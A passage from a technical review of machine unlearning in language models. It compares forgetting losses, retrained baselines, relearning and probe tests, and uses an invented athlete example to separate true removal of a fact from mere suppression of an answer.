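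Kwon and colleagues also added CUPID's three stages one at a time. Accuracy on the forgotten birds fell from 35.0% with no stages to 20.4% with one, 14.6% with two and 6.9% with all three. However, at least some of the figures reported for the one- and two-stage versions must be wrong, because each version's average accuracy is higher than the accuracy of its best-scoring group.

CUPID may not transfer well to facts in language models, because sharpness depends on how common an answer is as well as on how the model produces it. In the three-sport example, the model has learned every known athlete's sport equally well, with a memory score of 3.0. For a very small step, sharpness is proportional to the length of the gradient. At the output layer, if the internal states have equal lengths, sharpness is about nine times as high for a golfer as for a footballer because "golf" is rarer. CUPID would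 treat the golfers as real knowledge and the footballers as shortcuts. A developer could split the forget set by memory score instead.

### Aiming for a guess instead of zero

Most forgetting losses have no way to stop at the guessing level. The table shows how strongly each one pushes Ana's logit for "football" down as its probability falls. A negative number means the loss pushes the logit back up.

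| Forgetting loss | At 0.968 (known) | At 0.60 (guessing) | At 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| NPO with β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Target of 0.60 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.55 |

Guo and colleagues used the third loss because gradient ascent makes answers less likely than they would be in a model that never learned the fact. The third loss pushes less as the probability of "football" nears zero, but it still pushes hard when that probability is at the level of a guess. Only a loss with an explicit target stops at that level.

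Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, estimate what a model would answer if it had never been trained on the information to be forgotten. They show GPT-4o example questions with the true answers and the answers of a model without that training. GPT-4o then writes a similar uninformed answer, called a proxy, for each forget question. For an invented author who writes French literature, the model without that training answered "alternate history" and the proxy was "science fiction".

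During unlearning, EGUP compares the loss on the true answer with the loss on the proxy. According to the written description, it adds a penalty once the true answer becomes less likely than the proxy, which limits further forgetting. The pseudocode instead applies the penalty while the true answer is still more likely, which would speed up forgetting. Only the written description matches the method's stated purpose.

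EGUP also weights each forget fact separately. It gives less weight to facts whose representations are close to the average of the retain set, on the grounds that a model never taught them would probably still do fairly well on them. (The abstract mistakenly describes the opposite weighting.) For example, a question about what Ana plays would get less weight if the retain set had many questions about other athletes.

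Liu and colleagues tested EGUP on TOFU with several forgetting losses. With NPO plus a retain loss and ten authors to forget, EGUP raised the p-value for matching the never-taught model from 0.09 to 0.79 in Phi-1.5 and from 0.00008 to 0.96 in Llama-2-7B. General usefulness scores also rose slightly. EGUP didn't produce a match with every method, since the p-value stayed near 0.00001 in both models with plain gradient ascent on the same task. Even the best Llama run fell below the never-taught model's ROUGE score on the forget questions (0.30 compared with 0.39). These scores are for EGUP as a whole, and they don't isolate the effect of the proxies or separate the retained facts by answer.

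A single proxy answer also fails when the right answer is a common guess. If Ana plays football, a model never taught this fact would most likely output "football", so the proxy and the true answer are the same. Their losses are then always equal, so the penalty never applies and training can push the probability of "football" far below 0.60.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses a different stopping point. Its method, MASC, lowers the forgotten word's lead over the closest alternatives and leaves the other probabilities largely alone. This is a sensible way to stop a model from reciting a memorised passage, but it would overshoot for Ana, because "football" leads "tennis" by 0.30 even in a model with no information about her. DF-MCQ would also overshoot, because it aims for equal probabilities.

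The relation prior avoids these problems because it is a full set of probabilities. The developer can average the model's answers for many invented people, call the result $q$, and minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{Ana}})\big)+\lambda\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x_j)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_j)\big)$$

The first term moves the model's probabilities for Ana to the guessing level and no further. It can't prevent the shortcut alone, because lowering the probability of "football" for everyone can produce the same probabilities for Ana. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the answers for other people $x_j$ unchanged. These people should include real footballers and invented people, since the shortcut would make "football" less likely for both. This loss follows from the simplified formula and combines parts of existing methods, but it still needs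 testing on a real model.

### What each choice needs

| Choice | What the developer needs | What remains untested in the work above |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing answers in the forget set | Many requests and an estimate of the relation prior | Whether the calculated effect appears in a real model |
| Same-answer facts in the retain set | Footballers for training and others for testing | How well protection extends to untrained footballers |
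| SUITE's training data | Reverse questions, question-form controls and shared-word controls for each topic | Separate scores for facts with the same answer |
| JensUn++ | SUITE-style data, a refusal text and the original model's probabilities | Whether refusals spare the same answer for other subjects |
| Training only the lookup layers | Access to the weights and a way to find the layers | Removing one athlete's sport while scoring each sport separately |
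| CIR | Activations and gradients, with enough sentences to find common directions | Forget sets with one shared answer, and the effect of leaving gradients unfiltered |
| CUPID | Per-example sharpness and curvature | Any language model |
| Proxy answers | Sample answers from a never-taught model and a second language model | Common answers, where the proxy may equal the truth |
| The relation prior as a target | Answer probabilities for many invented people, plus same-answer retain facts | The complete loss |

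## Deciding whether the fact is gone

After unlearning, a developer must decide whether the probability of "football" after "Ana plays" is low enough. In the three-sport example, a model that never learned Ana's sport gives "football" a probability of 0.60, so perfect removal should leave it at 0.60. For a golfer, perfect removal should leave "golf" at 0.10. A fixed cutoff of 0.20 would reject the perfect removal for Ana. It would also accept a probability of 0.19 for the golfer, although the model would still give "golf" about twice the odds it gives for someone whose sport it never learned.

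Methods like gradient ascent don't stop at the never-taught level, which *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* calls the missing targets problem. Going past that level can reveal the fact, because "football" becomes unusually unlikely as an answer for Ana in particular. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can detect from a model's replies that it has been through NPO or RMU, but this doesn't show which fact was removed. Some privacy measures therefore use a retrained model as the baseline. PrivLeak, used in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), compares how well an attacker can recognise forget-set text as training data in the unlearned model and in a retrained one.

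### How far to trust a substitute for retraining

Even a retrained model is an imprecise target. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and then retrained them without the facts to be forgotten. They repeated the retraining three times for one model in each of five families. In the median family, the loss on 90% of the facts differed by no more than 0.93 nats (units of natural-log probability) between repeats. Across the five families, this limit ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. A difference of 0.93 nats changes an answer's probability by a factor of 2.5, so one retrained model can't show whether Ana's answer is too likely by a factor of two.

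Retraining may also change very little. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines whether an evaluator could miss a deletion even after exact retraining, and shows a case with little separation between the original and retrained models. One would expect little separation when a fact's answer is easy to guess.

Researchers can sometimes use an existing model that was never taught the fact. *Hubble* (2025) provides language models in matched versions, with and without certain inserted texts in their main training, so the version without them shows how a model behaves when it has never seen them. None of three unlearning methods, including RMU, made the largest model match that version on the forget set while keeping its performance elsewhere. These models are a good reference for research, but nobody has trained a matched version of a commercial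 model that leaves out Ana.

If a model learned the fact during fine-tuning, the base model from before fine-tuning can serve as the reference. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) subtracts the base model's loss on each question from the unlearned model's loss. A score near zero means the two models behave alike. The paper interprets larger positive scores as stronger forgetting, but a positive score also means the answer is less likely than in a model that never learned it. The base model is also an imperfect reference because it lacks everything else the fine-tuning taught, including how answers are usually worded.

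For a fact from the main training, the developer usually has to rely on the invented people who match Ana and supply the baseline for the memory score. Their average in the original model estimates the never-taught level, and their average in the unlearned model shows whether that level has moved. The developer needs both averages to tell removal from suppression.

Yang and Yeung combined invented facts with a base model. For each forgotten fact $F_i$ and each fact $P_j$ that no model had learned, they calculated

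$$\Delta_i^F=\ell_u(F_i)-\ell_0(F_i),\qquad \Delta_j^P=\ell_u(P_j)-\ell_0(P_j)$$

Here $\ell_u$ is the loss in the unlearned model and $\ell_0$ the loss in the base model, both on wordings that weren't used in training. Subtracting $\ell_0$ corrects for some facts being easier to guess from the start. If the forgotten facts have clearly lower scores than the never-learned ones, the unlearned model still contains some information about them. Across 45 test cases (nine models with five random seeds each), this test rejected the model from before unlearning all 45 times and accepted the retrained model 44 times.

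Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% were close enough to the never-learned level for retraining noise to explain the gap. The test also needs enough never-learned facts. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

For Ana's single fact this is $1/(n+1)$, so the developer needs at least 19 invented people to reach the usual 5% level. If the developer is choosing among ten unlearned models and corrects for the ten comparisons, they need at least 199. Adding invented people takes only a few more prompts.

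The wording of the prompt also matters. Some of Yang and Yeung's unlearned models closely matched the retrained model on the wordings used in training, but on new wordings their loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level expected if the facts had never been learned. This makes the true answers about 17 times as likely as they should be.

Invented facts are a poor reference when the retained data makes the forgotten answer easy to infer. On TOFU's largest task, the retrained model's loss on the forgotten answers was between about 0.5 and 2 nats. Its loss on wholly new questions was expected to be much higher, because matched questions that no model had learned had a loss near 8 nats. The test therefore rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. The same could happen with Ana if retained articles about her teammates make "football" easy to infer, since an invented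 person has no teammates.

To detect such cases, Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and measured how much of the fact it could then predict. In a controlled experiment, this estimate of how much forgetting was possible had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true amount. A developer could similarly write a prompt that gives an invented person Ana's retained facts, then measure how much more likely the model is to answer "football". This would probably overestimate the guessing level, because a model can use facts in its prompt more easily than facts it has to recall.

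Yang and Yeung also built a pure case of answer suppression by taking the model before unlearning and subtracting 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers, which left its knowledge intact. This model passed the test above in 28 of 45 cases, because the test detects only answers that are too likely. It still passed a fuller set of output tests in 12 cases, where the penalty happened to make the answers about as likely as in a model never taught the facts. Those tests did not include questions about other subjects with the same answers, which could have exposed the suppression.

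### Checking the tests on models with known contents

A developer with access to the weights can look for traces of the fact inside the model. In *Compared to What?*, Arsalan Kaleem tested whether these inspections can tell removal from suppression. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. The two models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, learned the cities of 48 people to forget and 60 people to keep. The remaining 48 were controls, and no model learned their cities. Kaleem then made three kinds of reference model:

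- The present model learned all 108 facts and never went through unlearning.
- The absent model learned only the 60 facts to keep, so it is a never-taught reference. Kaleem trained it with three random seeds.
- The suppressed models went through NPO with their lower layers frozen, so those layers still carried the forgotten facts.

To compare the methods fairly, Kaleem evaluated each model at the first point where it got at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the retained ones and had not become much worse at ordinary sentences. Gradient difference never met these conditions on either model, and RMU met them only on Qwen3. NPO met them in two of three runs on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 it generally qualified only under a looser limit on the damage.

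The next step compared the forgotten people's scores in each model with their scores in the absent model, using AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the tested model than another randomly chosen person does in the absent model. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50 |
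| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the true city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the city from the model's internal state. The logit lens applies the output layer to earlier layers, to check whether they already rank the city highly as an answer. For the relearning test, Kaleem retrained the model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much it improved on the other half. Kaleem compared this with the improvement after training on people the model had never learned about.

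Ordinary questions couldn't distinguish the suppressed models from the absent one (0.51 to 0.58), although the suppressed models still contained the facts. The internal tests could, but they gave conflicting results on the models unlearned with NPO and RMU. Probes detected no more in those models than in a never-taught model, yet the unlearned models relearned the facts faster. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a fact is gone. The relearning evidence for NPO is also fairly weak, because 0.58 isn't far above 0.5 and Kaleem ran that test on only one absent model, so its noise is unknown.

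The log-probability of the true city flagged every unlearned model. For the forgotten people, it averaged −9.0 nats in the absent GPT-2 and about −33 and −36 after NPO. Part of this drop was not specific to the forgotten people, since the log-probability also fell for the controls, by the 10 to 17 nats mentioned earlier. It fell by a further 8 to 10 nats for the forgotten people on GPT-2 and by a further 13 to 32 on Qwen3. RMU was more specific, with a drop of 1.2 nats for the controls (too small to distinguish from zero) and a further 6.7 for the forgotten people.

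Kaleem attributes the drop for the controls to general damage, but the damage looks more concentrated. The limits on damage allowed the average loss on ordinary sentences to rise by only about 0.2 nats per token, or 0.3 under the looser limit. Every control's birth city was also in the forget set, so suppression of the cities or damage to the relation could explain a drop of 10 nats or more. The models may also have become surer of wrong cities. Adding up the probabilities of all 12 cities would help check this. A lower total would mean that cities in general had become less likely, while an unchanged total would mean that the probability had moved to the wrong ones.

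The experiment also shows why a developer should measure the guessing level instead of calculating it. A model that guessed evenly among 12 cities would average −2.5 nats, but the absent GPT-2 averaged −9.0, probably because learning the other 60 facts had made it confidently name a wrong city when asked about a stranger. A developer who assumed even guessing would have set the target 6.5 nats too high.

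The 2.82-nat gap in Yang and Yeung's experiments is the opposite of the effect Kaleem found, though Kaleem describes them as the same phenomenon. Yang and Yeung's models had a lower loss than a never-taught model, so the forgotten answers were still too likely, whereas Kaleem's models had made them far too unlikely.

One of Kaleem's rules called a change specific if the internal states for forgotten people had moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. It wrongly rejected a method that provably erases all linear information about the cities on GPT-2, and wrongly accepted a suppressed model on Qwen3. Until Kaleem fixed it, a mistake in how the test code padded short prompts for GPT-2 also made a model that still had all the facts to be forgotten appear to have only 38% of them. Running every test on the original model first is an easy way to catch such errors. Both models were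 also small, and one-word answers about invented people may be easier to suppress than facts a large model was trained on many times.

### When a forgotten answer comes back

In a relearning test, evaluators train an unlearned model a little further and count how many forgotten answers return. A returning answer can be a guess, though evaluators usually take it as a sign that the fact was never removed. Suppose unlearning has lowered the probability of "football" to 0.12 for everyone. Training on a few other athletes could restore the old guessing level of 0.60, and the model would then answer "football" for Ana even if the link between her and football were gone.

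In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found such an effect on TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model became significantly better at the other questions. It had never learned the facts in those questions, so it must have picked up patterns they share with the training questions. Because there are ten questions per author, this holds only if the two groups cover different authors, as Feng and colleagues say they do. An unlearned model trained on retained TOFU questions could improve on forgotten ones in the same way.

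As a control, the developer should put a never-taught model through the same relearning, with the same data and number of steps, and compare the final scores as well as the gains. If the unlearned model goes from 5% to 55% and the never-taught model from 30% to 55%, the unlearned model has gained twice as much only because suppression made it start lower, and both have ended at the same guessing level. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar comparison. Its models, made by training a fresh network to imitate an unlearned one, relearned harmful abilities about as fast as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Developers should aim for that speed, since any model can learn with enough training.

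A developer without a never-taught model can recalculate the memory score after relearning. If "football" has a probability of 0.75 for both Ana and the invented people, the score is zero and the answer is a guess. If the probability is 0.95 for Ana and 0.75 for the invented people, the score is about 1.8, which is evidence that part of the link between Ana and football survived. The relearning data must not mention Ana's sport.

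Guessing can't explain every recovery. In the experiment by Yoon and colleagues, full names came back, and a model that had never seen those names would have almost no chance of guessing them. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model that scored 29.9% on dangerous biology questions and 62.4% after training on only five retained examples, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Five examples could hardly have taught it the answers, though testing a model that was never taught them would still be a useful check on how much of the gain came from the question format.

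The amount of relearning also needs a limit, because long retraining can make a properly unlearned model look damaged. Yang and Yeung retrained their original models on facts the models already knew and measured how far the outputs drifted. In 31 of 45 cases, the drift exceeded the limit they had planned to use, and it generally grew with the number of steps.

Adversarial prompts may also add knowledge rather than recover it. Some attacks search for a 100-token string that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than it would take to encode the answers that one attack recovered. They also made a string using a model that had memorised the biology test, and it raised the original model's score on that test from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string can inject knowledge,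 but it may instead have helped the model use what it already knew, especially as they optimised it on only seven questions. In another test, an attack brought accuracy to 53.9% when they scored the letter of the chosen option, but only to 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. A developer should therefore test in the format that users will see, and try the same attack on a model that was never taught the fact, if there is one.

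### Reliance on shortcut cues after unlearning

In *Calibration vs Decision Making*, Shukla and Modi examine which words drive a model's answer. They turned TOFU into four-option questions and tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after unlearning. For each prediction, they found the ten words that most influenced the chosen option. They counted the prediction as relying on a shortcut if at least one of those words was among the 5% most strongly correlated with that option across the dataset. In one example, the influential words were "does" and "about" instead of the author's name or the topic.

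This table gives the share of such predictions on the retained questions:

| Model | 1% of authors forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 87.5% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Gradient difference | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| NPO | 85.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| DPO | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

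Shukla and Modi conclude that unlearning increases reliance on shortcuts. The share rises at 5% and 10%, but it also rises in the retrained model, which never went through unlearning. The unlearned models are at most 2.5 points higher than the retrained model. Every share is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit a sample of only 40 predictions. In a sample of that size, the largest rise in the table would be three predictions.

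On the forgotten questions, the gap at 10% was wider, with a share of 82.5% for the retrained model and 90% to 95% for the unlearned ones. At 5%, though, the retrained model's share was 97.5%, as high as any of the others.

### Reading the results together

No single score can show whether the fact is gone, but a few groups of questions can usually distinguish the main explanations. The decision table below uses the controls described earlier, and "steady" means a change too small to matter. Entries refer to the probability or log-odds of the correct answer, except in the last column, which uses invented people and gives the score for "football".

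| Diagnosis | Ana (to forget) | Same answer, such as Bruno | Different answer, same relation | Different answer, other relations | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact removed | Falls to the level for invented people | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Answer suppressed | Falls but stays above invented people | Falls | Steady or rises | Steady | Falls |
| Relation damaged | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady | Falls if all sports are suppressed, steady if only the links are lost |
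| General damage | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Often falls |
| Still recalled | Stays above invented people | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
| Merely guessed | Matches invented people before and after | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |

"Fact removed" and "merely guessed" look alike after unlearning, so the developer needs Ana's score from before it to tell them apart.

None of the rows covers the case where Ana's score falls below the invented people's while everyone else's stays steady. In that case, the method has pushed her answer down too far. The developer should go back to an earlier point in training, because a score below guessing level can't show whether the link is gone. Refusals should be counted separately because they can't show this either.

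In this invented case, 36 footballers have asked for facts about them to be removed, and a developer has applied gradient difference to those facts. Each control group has 100 people. Scores are average log-odds, and each standard error applies to both the score after unlearning and the drop in score.

| Group | Before | After | Drop | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footballers to forget | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
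| Other footballers | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Tennis players | 2.2 | 3.7 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| People asked about their birthplace | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Invented people, "football" | 0.4 | −2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Marking the answers right or wrong would suggest that the unlearning had worked. If the developer samples one answer for each of the 36 footballers and 19 are right, the accuracy is 53%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 69%. The original guessing level of 60% is well inside that interval.

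However, the guessing level has fallen too. The probability of "football" for invented people dropped from 0.60 to 0.12, so 53% is now far too high for a guess. The memory score fell from 3.0 before unlearning to 2.1, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.5. Control-adjusted forgetting is only 0.9 (0.5 to 1.3), while answer-specific spillover is 3.9 (3.6 to 4.2). Results for tennis players improved and those for birthplaces barely changed, which rules out damage to the relation or the whole model as the main cause. The diagnosis is answer suppression, with perhaps a third of the link removed. More of the same training would mostly suppress "football" further, so the developer should return to the original model and change the method.

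Suppose the developer does that, adding some footballers to the retain set and testing on others. This time the footballers to forget end at 0.5 and the invented people at 0.4, with the same standard errors, and the control groups are steady. The remaining memory score is 0.1, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.5. This interval includes zero, but a very small test would also produce one that does, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much memory is too little to matter. If that margin was 0.6, a fifth of the original score, the whole interval fits inside it and the diagnosis is that the facts have been removed.

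That verdict is about the average of 36 people, so one person's fact could have survived without moving the average much. Before telling Ana that her fact is gone, the developer should compare her score with the spread of scores among the invented people, repeat the question in new wordings, and check that a short round of relearning doesn't raise the probability of "football" more for her than for them.
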